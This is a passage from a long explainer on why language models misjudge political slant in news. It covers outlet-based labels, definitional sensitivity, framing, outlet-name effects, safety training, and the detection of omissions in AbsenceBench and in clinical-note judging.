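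AllSides reviewers read individual articles to rate the outlet as a whole. In December 2025, AllSides had six reviewers rate 15 headlines and 7 full articles from The Bulwark, a political news and opinion site. It pooled their scores and moved the site from "Lean Right" to "Left". In a dataset that labels articles by their outlet's rating, the same Bulwark article could be labeled right-leaning in one edition and left-leaning in the next. The news aggregator Ground News also classifies articles by outlet. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it classes the Associated Press as left-leaning, so a plain AP report on a flood would count as left-leaning coverage.

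The BASIL dataset gives a rough idea of how often a plain report inherits a partisan label, because a human annotator judged the leaning of each of its 300 articles separately. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) reports the results by outlet.

| Outlet (100 articles each) | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| *New York Times* | 31 | 54 | 15 |
| *Huffington Post* | 38 | 52 | 10 |

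Labeling every Fox article "right", every *Times* article "center" and every *Huffington Post* article "left" would match the annotator's judgments on 142 articles (50 + 54 + 38), or 47.3 percent, for a kappa of 0.21. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the test by Kennedy and colleagues, matched the AllSides labels on 48.0 percent of articles, for a kappa of 0.221. The annotator also chose "center" 144 times, compared with 100 under the outlet labels, so by the standard of that test this person would have shown center-collapse too.

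The articles and outlets differ between the two studies, and AllSides may pick articles that highlight the contrast between outlets, which would make its labels fit better than these do. Treating the *Times* as center is also debatable, although counting it as left would lower the match to 119 articles. Bad labels can't explain all of the error, because all nine models were scored against the same labels and DeepSeek V3.2 still did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a good part of the apparent error may be models correctly reading plain articles from partisan outlets.

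The opposite problem matters more for omission. An article from a center outlet gets the label "center" even if it leaves out a decisive fact, and a model that detects the gap and answers "right" is marked wrong. AllSides' *Media Bias* page warns that a center outlet "may still omit important perspectives" or publish individual articles that are biased. AllSides wants its ratings to reflect the average judgment of Americans, so its "center" marks a position in public opinion. Baly and colleagues also say that their center class means a centrist ideology, not freedom from bias. Researchers have nonetheless used center outlets as a stand-in for neutral news. *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021), which describes a system trained on sets of left, center and right articles from AllSides, notes that the literature treats center publishers as free of bias, but acknowledges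 that even the most neutral publisher's articles may contain some.

Training on such labels improves a model's score, but it is unclear what the model has learned. When Chatterjee trained GPT-4o mini on AllSides labels, its macro-F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.72. The model may have learned to recognize slant or just each outlet's writing style. Baly and colleagues worried about the second possibility, so they tested their classifiers on outlets that were not in the training data.

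Chatterjee also estimated how much a warmer tone toward Donald Trump moves an article's label to the right, on a scale where left is 0, center is 1 and right is 2. Going from a fairly cold article to a fairly warm one moved Llama 3.3's label by 0.316 and the untrained GPT-4o mini's by 0.255, but the AllSides label by only 0.135, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Chatterjee concludes that the models exaggerate an effect found in human judgment. If each article takes its outlet's AllSides label, the gap could instead arise because that label stays the same however a particular article treats Trump.

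Other raters, such as Ad Fontes Media, start from individual articles. Its analysts score each article for political position, language and "comparison", and build the outlet's rating from those scores. When analysts differ widely, a second politically balanced panel rates the article again. Labels like these would test a model more fairly than outlet labels, but would cost much more per article.

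### One article, 24 definitions

With AllSides and FIGNEWS, the definition of bias varies along with the annotators, the texts and the procedure. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) varied only the definition. They used 300 English-language articles from 39 outlets and recruited 354 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person read six articles and rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that the article contained linguistic, gender, political and context bias.

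For each of the four categories, the researchers took three concepts from earlier scholarship and wrote a short and a long definition of each, 24 in all. The short definitions had one example, while the long ones had three and explained the concept in more detail. Each participant got one randomly chosen definition per category and never saw the alternatives, so no one could guess that the study was about the definitions.

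The three concepts of context bias cover much of the dispute about neutrality:

- **Omission.** The article leaves out facts needed to interpret its main claim fairly.
- **Asymmetric treatment of sources.** The article gives one side's quotes, reasons and evidence much more room or weight than the other's.
- **Gratuitous emotional detail.** The article adds unnecessary background that is likely to sway the reader's feelings, such as a plaintiff's old bankruptcies in a story about a consumer complaint.

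The budget story expands the researchers' own example of omission, in which spending on "administration" rises 20 percent because a city reclassified the category. The story is biased under the omission definition but not under the other two, since Hale and Brandt get equal room and there is no emotional background. A person or model that rates it 1 for asymmetric treatment is right.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) then rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions. The table shows the difference in average rating between the two concepts that were furthest apart. The agreement column gives Krippendorff's alpha among people who rated the same article under the same definition.

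| Category | Agreement among people | Shift: people | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gender | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Political | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Context | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

For context bias, changing the concept moved people's average rating by at most 0.21 points and the models' by 0.71 to 0.78, more than three times as far. (Llama's ratings barely shifted for gender bias because it gave almost every article the lowest rating.) Wessel and colleagues report the size of the context shifts but not the average for each context definition, so the published results don't show whether asking about omission raises or lowers a model's rating. Anyone could work this out from the full set of 37,296 ratings, which they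 released as the Multi-Definition Bias Detection Dataset (MUDD).

Longer definitions of the same concept changed ratings little. Among people, length made a detectable difference only for linguistic bias, where the average rose from 3.24 to 3.50, and it had no detectable effect on Claude's ratings. The exceptions were mostly in the small models, and they were inconsistent. For example, a longer definition of context bias raised Qwen's ratings and lowered Llama's by about the same modest amount. Someone who wants a model to look for missing facts should therefore include omission in the definition, since another paragraph about bias in general is unlikely to help.

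Wessel and colleagues suggest that definitions affect models' ratings more than people's because people bring a general sense of "bias" to the task and partly apply it whatever the instructions, while models follow the wording more literally. They did not test this, and the procedure may also explain the difference. Models received one definition at a time, next to the article, while participants had to keep four in mind through six articles. Participants reopened the context definition in only about a fifth of cases, so some may have been rating from a hazy memory of it.

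The context result looks less solid than the others when GPT-4o's answers are checked for consistency. The researchers ran the model five times on a subset of the articles, with some randomness in its answers. For context bias, the largest shift between concepts was only 1.3 times the typical spread among repeated answers to the same question, compared with 3.5 to 4.1 times for the other three categories. The shift in the average is real, but a single GPT-4o rating of context bias is weak evidence about an individual article.

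The models also rated the articles as less biased overall. Their average ratings across all categories ranged from 2.09 to 2.45, compared with a human average of 3.11. This fits the lean toward neutral labels in other studies, and here the outlet's reputation can't explain it. It does not prove that the models missed anything, because no one established how much bias the articles contained, and people who have just read a definition of bias may see too much of it. Agreement between models doesn't settle the question either, because models can agree with each other and still differ greatly from readers. GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82, but the models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.26 to 0.51.

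### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Little of the disagreement among people about context bias comes from how it is defined. Two people rating the same article under the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average across the four categories, and their agreement on context bias was close to the lowest of the four. Changing the definition shifted ratings by only 0.21 points. Even if every researcher used the same definition, annotators would still disagree about which articles have context bias.

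The participants saw only the article, so they often could only guess whether something was missing. The alpha of 0.18 may reflect that guessing more than a dispute about which facts matter. If so, it may not support the even-treatment view, which holds that judgments of omission are too personal to serve as a standard. To separate guessing from disagreement, a researcher would have to show people the missing fact and ask whether the article needed it. Hale's and Brandt's supporters could plausibly agree about the $1.6 million once they had seen the accounts.

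Wessel and colleagues found that participants' political orientation had almost no effect on their average ratings in this experiment, though the 2016 study would suggest a larger one. This doesn't rule out partisan disagreement about particular articles, because a Republican who sees bias in stories about Republican scandals can have the same average rating as a Democrat who sees it in stories about Democratic ones.

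The dispute over what bias means therefore excuses some of the models' apparent errors but not others. A model told that balance means "center" is right to rate the stripped story as balanced, and low agreement with outlet labels is weak evidence for any conclusion. But if someone gives a model the omission definition and the council's accounts, and it still finds nothing missing, it has failed by that definition.

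### Changes to annotation

Researchers have tried to get better labels by writing more detailed guidelines, but this did not reliably help in FIGNEWS. The organizers scored each team's guidelines on eight points, such as clear categories, examples and advice on ambiguous cases. The five teams that met all eight points had an average internal kappa of 0.35, while the three teams that met only three points averaged 0.47. These results show that thorough guidelines don't guarantee that people will apply them the same way. There were too few teams to show that detailed guidelines do harm, and the winning team, NLPColab, met seven of the eight points.

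*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. It defines 38 types of bias in six families, with examples and advice on how to recognize each type. It reports less ambiguity than earlier schemes, but this finding comes from comparing the schemes themselves and doesn't show that annotators would agree more. It illustrates its types with a sample of 155 single sentences, which are too short to show what an article left out.

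Using several definitions per category is more promising. Wessel and colleagues recommend annotating with at least two distinct concepts and reporting how far the results differ. The budget story would then get one rating for omission and another for the treatment of sources. A high score on the first and a low one on the second would describe it correctly, whereas annotators giving a single "bias" score have to decide for themselves what counts as neutral. Similarly, crowdworkers for *BiasLab*, a dataset of 300 political articles, rate each article's sentiment toward Democrats and toward Republicans on two independent scales and indicate their reasons. The separate scales help distinguish an article that is cool toward both parties from one that praises both, but a reader who doesn't know about a missing fact can't give it as a reason.

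Marking the biased words makes labels easier to check, but it favors lexical bias. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers with annotation experience marked biased words in statements of 40 to 70 words from news articles. They agreed with one another more than annotators in earlier work had. The study then graded each statement by its share of biased words, leaving out function words such as "the". Up to 10 percent counted as low bias and more than 30 percent as high. This suits the study's stated subject, linguistic bias. As a general measure, it would fail on the budget story, which would get the best possible grade because its reporter used no biased words.

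Experts bring experience and a shared vocabulary, but they can agree with each other and still differ from everyone else, as close-knit teams did in FIGNEWS. A panel with mixed politics partly guards against this, because agreement across political lines is better evidence than agreement among colleagues. AllSides had six people review The Bulwark, two each from the left, center and right, and all of them placed the site left of center, though they differed on how far. Even a mixed panel can judge only from what its members know, and political experts would have had no more access to the town's accounts than anyone else.

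Having annotators read rival articles is the one change that can supply a missing fact. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues each read three articles on similar stories, one from the left, one from the center and one from the right, in random order. An annotator who read the stripped budget story next to a rival that explained the $1.6 million would see what was missing. But people may also start to judge articles against one another, so that a mild report seems left-leaning beside a fiercely right-leaning one. The method also depends on at least one outlet having reported the missing fact. If all three outlets had printed the 20 percent figure without the accounting change, comparing their articles would not have revealed the omission.

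## Why do models miss slant carried by emphasis and framing?

A reader doesn't need a rival article to find the slant in the reordered version of the budget story, because every fact is on the page:

> Residents "paying more for desks," opposition leader says
>
> The town council debated its budget on Tuesday night. Administration spending rose 20 percent, from $10 million last year to $12 million. "Residents are paying more for desks and getting less on their streets," said Ruth Hale, who leads the opposition. "This budget keeps every library open and every road crew at work," said Tom Brandt, who leads the majority. The council votes on March 14. The increase includes $1.6 million for staff whom the council used to count under other departments.

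The headline repeats Hale's accusation, so her view comes first and appears twice, while Brandt's appears once. The headline also implies that Brandt's majority is to blame. The explanation of the 20 percent figure comes four sentences after it, following the date of the vote, and many readers will have stopped by then. Both this version and the complete one quote two politicians and nobody from the finance office, so the choice of sources doesn't explain the difference between them.

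*Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (Lin, Li and Wong, 2023) defines an article as framed if it includes several parties but gives them unequal weight through position, length or the tone of the selected material. This case fits the definition because Hale has the better position and, counting the headline, more space, even though each quote still has twelve words.

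A detector that only counts words would miss nearly all of this. The body contains the same sentences as the complete version, so counting words or adding up separate sentence scores gives the same result for both. Only the headline's wording differs, and it is mild. Language models process word order, so they could notice the difference, which leaves the question of why they might still answer "neutral".

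Language models do react to framing. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote several Chinese headlines for each of 60 events, half of them invented. Four Chinese models rated how severe each event was and how misleading each headline was, on five-point scales. Compared with a plain headline, one with emotional wording and an approximate number raised the severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive headline lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. Also giving the models the article reduced the shift in severity ratings by 54 to 80 percent.

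The models also partly recognized the framing. A negative verb in the headline raised the models' misleadingness ratings by 0.33 to 1.06 points and those of 20 human raters by 0.76. All four models rated positive headlines as less misleading than negative ones. But the framing in all these headlines came from changed wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model detects framing when a writer only moves a sentence.

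Framing is easier to see when a reader can compare versions of the same story. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy and colleagues had models and people each pick the neutral article out of three versions, and found moderate agreement, with a kappa of about 0.5. A model that receives only the reordered budget story has no other version to compare it with.

### Tone

A model that judges slant only by how warm or cold the language is could easily rate the reordered story as neutral. The accounting sentence has a neutral tone wherever it appears, so moving it to the end doesn't make the article any colder.

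Some researchers build this shortcut into their tools. In *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, Hoxha and Qirici (2026) had the model Gemma 4 label Albanian news articles as positive, neutral or negative. They calculated an outlet's "framing bias" on a topic as its share of positive articles minus its share of negative ones. In one of their prompts for American news, Wang and colleagues also told the model to pay particular attention to tone.

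Chatterjee examined whether models rely on tone in 1,265 AllSides articles when the prompt doesn't mention it. Llama 3.3 scored the sentiment toward the people and ideas in each article from −1 to +1. Chatterjee averaged these scores by topic and grouped topics that often appear together, such as immigration, abortion and religion. Chatterjee used the same sentiment scores with four sets of left, center and right labels, which came from AllSides, GPT-4o mini, a version of GPT-4o mini trained further on AllSides labels, and Llama 3.3.

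A plain correlation between tone and label could be misleading, because some topics may both attract gloomy coverage and appear more often in articles from one side. Chatterjee used a method called double machine learning to remove the influence of topic:

1. One statistical model predicts each article's label from the topics it covers.
2. Another predicts the article's tone from the same topics.
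3. A regression then relates what is left over from both predictions:

label − predicted label = θ × (tone − predicted tone) + error

Here θ is the estimated change in the label when an article's tone is one point warmer than its topics would suggest. Labels run from 0 (left) to 2 (right), so a negative θ means that a warmer tone moves the label to the left. The table lists the four groups of topics in which Chatterjee found a statistically significant effect of tone for a model.

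| Topics | Model | θ for the model | θ for AllSides labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | GPT-4o mini | −0.015 | −0.014 |
| Foreign affairs and climate | GPT-4o mini, trained further | −0.013 | −0.014 |
| Social issues | GPT-4o mini, trained further | −0.023 | Above zero |
| Trump's presidency | GPT-4o mini, trained further | +0.018 | Below zero |

No effect was significant for the AllSides labels or for Llama 3.3. Chatterjee concludes that the trained model relies on tone in a way the experts do not. But in the first two rows, the AllSides estimate is almost the same as the model's, only less certain. Only the last two rows suggest a difference, and those effects are tiny. With a θ of −0.023, going from the coldest possible tone to the warmest would move a label by less than a twentieth of the distance between left and center.

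These averages include many articles that don't mention the topics at all, so Chatterjee also looked at 335 articles that do discuss foreign affairs or climate. Warming the tone from −0.3 to 0 moved the trained model's label 0.108 of a step to the left. Almost all of this effect, 0.105, was separate from any change in tone toward Trump-related topics. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chatterjee's figures are inconsistent. 335 is 26 percent of 1,265, yet Chatterjee says almost 99 percent of articles don't mention these topics.

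The previous section's larger effects for tone toward Donald Trump concern only one topic. Chatterjee considers the grouped estimates more reliable, and in those the AllSides labels move in the opposite direction.

No person checked Llama's sentiment scores, and the study's analysis doesn't account for the outlet, which probably determines most AllSides labels. More importantly, three of the four significant effects appeared only after training on those labels. The off-the-shelf version of GPT-4o mini showed one very small effect and Llama 3.3 showed none, so the study provides little evidence that reliance on tone makes off-the-shelf models miss framing.

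### The outlet's name

The evidence that models rely on the outlet's name is much firmer, because a researcher can change the name without changing the article. Park and Kim (2025) did this with 4,500 AllSides articles in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*. Each model labeled every article once without an outlet name and once with each of nine names, three each from the left, center and right, including the *Guardian*, the BBC and Fox News. The effect of a name is the label with the name minus the label without it, where left is −1, center is 0 and right is 1.

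Park and Kim summarize the effects in two scores from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the average size of the shift, whatever its direction. Coherence is the share of outlet groups that show the expected effect: a shift to the left for left-leaning outlets, a shift to the right for right-leaning ones, and a shift of no more than 0.3 for center outlets. A model unaffected by the names would still score 0.33 for coherence, because it would always meet the condition for center outlets. The combined score is the root mean square of the two.

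| Model | Sensitivity | Coherence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.439 | 0.605 | 0.529 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.479 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.426 | 0.525 | 0.478 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.468 | 0.482 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.266 | 0.532 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.387 |

By this measure, all six models followed the outlets' reputations to some extent. GPT-4.1 changed its labels least, but its changes were often in the expected direction.

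Invented outlet names had a similar effect. Park and Kim made them by combining parts of real names, as in "Millennial Times". Left-sounding names moved Qwen's average label 0.28 to the left, and right-sounding names moved it 0.45 to the right, nearly half the distance from center to right. Qwen can't have known anything about these outlets, so it must have responded to the associations of the words in their names.

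Names had the most influence on articles without a strong slant. This was clearest in a second set of 1,273 articles, which were labeled individually rather than by outlet. If the text gives a model little evidence of slant, as might be the case with the budget story, the name can decide the label. Two prompts used by Wang and colleagues encourage this by listing outlets by political leaning, and one also instructs the model to consider the outlet if the article mentions it.

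Party names can have a similar influence. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used language models to repeat an earlier experiment in which people judged whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral. Naming the party that made a statement had biased people's judgments only when the party was extreme, but it also biased the models' judgments when the party was center-left or center-right.

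Reliance on outlet names can't explain errors in tests that don't supply them. The nine models in *Left, Right, or Center?* received only the headline and text, and most still overused "center". Some articles mention their own outlet, but probably not enough to produce that pattern. The outlet's name matters more in everyday use, where it often appears beside the article. The same reordered story could then get different labels on two websites, and neither label would show that the model had responded to the order of the facts.

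### Training and testing on loaded words

In 2023, one version of ChatGPT missed most bias even when it was carried by loaded wording. Lin and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-16k on sentences from Chinese-language news about COVID-19. For lexical bias, its precision was 0.846 but its recall was 0.065, so it missed more than 93 percent of the sentences with that bias.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. A year later, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024) tested three small open-weight models on BABE, a set of English news sentences labeled by experts, in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*. Recall ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 and precision from 0.81 to 0.83. Comparing the two studies doesn't measure progress directly, because the languages and sentences differed and the later models saw up to eight solved examples with explanations. But models can now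 find most loaded sentences under favorable conditions, and the 2026 models that Fettach and De Bie tested flagged several kinds of bias too often. There is no comparable evidence of improvement on slant carried by order or emphasis.

One possible reason is that researchers have mostly trained and tested bias detectors on wording. Horych and colleagues call lexical bias the most popular part of media bias detection among language-processing researchers, and their study shows how this focus on wording can pass from one system to another. They had the three models label 64,712 news sentences for lexical bias, kept a balanced set of 48,330, and used part of it to train a much smaller classifier. They then compared this classifier with one trained on about 3,000 human-labeled sentences from BABE.

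The classifier trained on the models' labels was more sensitive to loaded words. When the researchers inserted words such as "shockingly" and "outrageous" into neutral sentences, it labeled them "biased", as expected, 66.4 percent of the time, compared with 41.3 percent for the classifier trained on human labels. It was also slightly more likely to change its answer after irrelevant changes, such as swapping one place name for another.

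Their scoring on BASIL shows how a benchmark can penalize a model for finding bias in anything but wording. The task was to find lexical bias, so sentences with informational bias counted as unbiased. Both classifiers often flagged such sentences, which counted as an error. Informational passages outnumber lexical ones in BASIL by more than two to one, so a detector that got better at finding bias in the choice of facts could score much worse.

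Testing sentences one at a time also can't measure whether a model detects slant in their order. The complete and reordered budget stories have the same sentences in the body, so a perfect sentence-level detector would give each of those sentences the same label in both stories.

This explanation fits the reordered story well, but the evidence comes from small classifiers built for one task. Horych and colleagues asked for lexical bias, so their classifier responds to loaded words, as expected. Their study doesn't show that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 or Claude learned what "bias" means from datasets like these. Those models may have picked up the same focus on loaded words from ordinary writing about bias, but that would need separate evidence.

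### Safety training

Training models to avoid harmful or offensive answers may also teach them to prefer the political center. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for center-collapse. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that safety training strongly shapes how models frame politics, but they did not test it.

Their main evidence is the contrast with Grok 4. Grok 4 wrote the most recognizably slanted summaries, and its developer, xAI, emphasizes that it should not refuse controversial questions unnecessarily. But Grok 4 also overused "center" when it labeled articles, so the contrast applies only to writing summaries, not to labeling articles.

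In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) had GPT-3.5 label posts on the Chinese social media platform Weibo about the Russia–Ukraine war as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. They then reviewed the labels with subject experts and changed many from neutral to pro-Russian, including the label on a post reporting that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. They also had Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon label the posts. These models had differed in how they handled prompts that invite stereotypes, and Rogers and Zhang report that models with more bias mitigation labelled more posts neutral.

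These four models differ in much more than their safety training. The prompt could also explain the neutral labels. Its examples of partisan language were slang insults, such as "squid" for Ukrainian soldiers, and it defined neutral posts as factual updates that do not assign blame. A model following those instructions could label a calm but selective post "neutral" even without safety training.

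A better test is to compare the same model before and after its developer trains it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Before this training, the base model has only learned to predict text. The training includes safety training but also much else. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked three pairs of models whether they supported or opposed politicians' social media posts. The models could also answer "neutral" or "not sure".

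| Model | Neutral answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Training made neutral answers more common in all three pairs, but the question was about the model's own position. A model can take no side on a post and still identify it as partisan.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentence openings. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the foundation's voice, while the trained model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. Tam also measured the model's internal activity along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. The range of scores shrank from about 1.75 to 0.40 after training, but the direction still separated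 the two parties' tweets.

Tam concludes that training cuts the link between a model's partisan knowledge and what it writes, without erasing the knowledge. If something similar happens when a model judges articles, a model that labels a slanted article "neutral" may still have the information to recognize the slant. Tam did not test this, and politicians' tweets are usually more openly partisan than the budget story.

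In some tests, training moves models away from the center. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), most base models answered political survey questions from near the center, while the trained versions answered much like strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that base models were close to neutral and shifted left after training. Tam suggests that the format explains the difference, because surveys that force a choice don't allow a balanced answer. If so, trained models give neutral answers when they can, and a question with the options left, center and right lets them do that. But Llama 3.1 8B wrote balanced text in Tam's study, and a model of the same name and size did not overuse "center" in the test of nine models. Apparently, a model can write in a balanced way without judging other people's writing as balanced.

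Park and Kim compared base and trained models on news articles and found that the trained versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small followed outlet names more closely. A partisan name therefore tends to move a trained model's answer away from "center", which does not fit the idea that training simply makes models cautious. But base models are also worse at following instructions, and erratic answers would lower their coherence scores. A direct test of the safety explanation would be to count how often each version answers "center" when it sees the article without an outlet name.

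Even if training did raise that count, it would explain only part of the problem. A general preference for "center" should make models miss loaded wording as well as a slanted order of facts, yet models can find most loaded sentences when asked.

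## Why is missing information harder to notice than loaded wording?

If a reporter writes that spending "ballooned", a model can find the slant by reading the sentence. The budget story with the $1.6 million explanation removed has no such sentence, and nothing in its text shows that anything is missing.

A model can fail here because it lacks the missing fact. The article doesn't mention the accounting change, so a model given only the article can't identify it, however well it reasons. At most, it can flag the one-year jump of a fifth in administration spending as needing explanation.

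A model can also have the missing fact and still not detect that the article omits it. Suppose someone pastes the accounts and the article into the prompt and asks whether the article is fair. The model might check each statement in the article against the accounts, find them all correct and answer "neutral". The fact could also come from training on years of climate science, which covers what a falsely balanced climate story from the 1990s leaves out, but the model still has to retrieve it when processing the story.

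Giving a model more information solves the first problem but may not solve the second. Researchers isolate the second problem by giving a model everything it needs to find an omission and checking whether it does.

### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, showed 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. The task requires no outside knowledge and no judgment about which lines matter, and a simple program that compares the two texts could solve it.

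Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71.2 percent, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6 percent. GPT-4o reached 42.0 percent. The top two models both used extra reasoning before answering. They found nearly all the missing numbers (95.4 and 96.0 percent) but did badly on code (30.9 and 40.0 percent).

The researchers also gave three of the models a reversed test, with lines from Harry Potter inserted into the poems and code. The models scored about 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86.2 percent on code. Fu and colleagues report that scores were on average 56.9 percent lower for omissions than for insertions, which, judging by the scores, means percentage points. Part of that gap is probably due to how odd the insertions were. A line about Harry Potter stands out in code even without the original for comparison, whereas a poem that has lost a line may still read well. A loaded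 word also stands out in an otherwise even news report.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text to one another. For each token, the model computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" for every token up to that point. The better a key matches, the more its token influences the result. A deleted line has no tokens in the edited copy, so it has no keys to match.

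To test this idea, the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder. A placeholder with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 66.9 to 83.3 percent, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The average gain was 41.9 percent of the original score, or 35.7 percent including results for a second placeholder, a row of underscores.

The gain from placeholders fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A placeholder also shows the model where to look, which would make the task easier for any reader. Attention can also represent absence. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), a study of models' internal features, describes a feature that certain tokens activate unless the token "twitter" also appears in the text, so the active feature implicitly encodes that "twitter" is absent.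 Finding a deleted line is harder than detecting the absence of one particular token the model has learned to respond to, because the model must first work out which line to look for.

These scores describe models from the first half of 2025. In June 2026, the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models, with a top score of 71.2. Newer models may do much better. In 2025, extra reasoning helped the two models tested with and without it, but only by 7.9 percent on average, and it used about 8,000 more tokens per answer.

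### Missing facts in clinical notes

Judging news is more like looking for a missing fact than for a deleted line. Matching text is enough to find a deleted line but not a missing fact, because a writer can express the same fact in many ways. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested the search for missing facts on notes of medical consultations. Doctors increasingly use AI programs to draft such notes, and a second model often checks the draft against a transcript. In three earlier audits of these programs, omissions made up 54 to 86.3 percent of all errors.

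To build matched pairs of notes, the researchers listed the facts in each transcript, prepared a note containing the important ones, and then made a copy with a single error. In 293 pairs, the flawed copy omitted a fact, such as a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In 202 others, it contained an added or altered statement. The judge, a GPT model, saw the transcript with one note at a time.

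The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge, which scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Four of those eight versions had instructions to check only whether the transcript supported the note, so they could be expected to miss omissions. The other four are more informative because they also had to check whether anything important was missing. They scored 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content. Asking about completeness narrowed this gap only a little.

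In practice, a judge must decide whether to flag a single note without a correct copy to compare it with. The table shows how often several methods flagged notes with an omission and how often they wrongly flagged complete ones.

| Method | Flawed notes flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Same verdict, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
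| Score from 0 to 10, eight votes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts and checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes/no judge caught the most omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the complete notes. Fox and colleagues call a method usable only if it clearly separates flawed notes from complete ones with at most 10 percent false alarms. None of the first three methods met that standard. Voting mostly repeated the same mistakes.

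Rewording the prompts had mixed results. One judge, which the researchers' company used in its own product, had a prompt that said omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1 to 25.6 percent without increasing false alarms, but the false-alarm rate was already 12.1 percent. The team also used a program that automatically rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score better, but its improvements disappeared on notes it had not used in the search.

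### Turning one open question into many closed ones

The last two methods in the table work better because they replace the question "Is anything missing?" with questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" The more elaborate one has four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
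3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The other method puts the list and the checks into one prompt and lets the model reason. It caught more of the flawed notes at about a tenth of the cost, but it outputs only a score. The four-step method identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it immediately.

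On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised this only to 0.634, while requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and flawed notes contained 92.9 percent. A single "bias score" for a news article could hide a decisive omission in the same way.

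More reasoning also helped, raising the plain judge's score from 0.570 to 0.670, about halfway to the fact-by-fact method's score. It improved the detection of added and altered content too, so the difference between the two kinds of error did not shrink, although only 20 pairs in that comparison had added or altered content.

The fact-by-fact method may do well because it resembles the way the researchers built the test, which also started by listing facts from the transcript. A cruder method with different prompts and a different model for listing the facts did about as well on paired discrimination, which makes this explanation less likely. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the four-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which answer, and agreed with the four-step method every time. But the physician was one of the study's authors,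 the team sells evaluation tools, and no outside clinician has checked the omission labels.

The results also come mainly from one family of models. When the team repeated two of the eight versions with a Gemini model, it scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. The better version didn't list any facts, yet it flagged about a fifth of the flawed notes with at most 3.6 percent false alarms. So an ordinary prompt can work well enough to be usable with some models, though Gemini had the advantage of reasoning before it answered.

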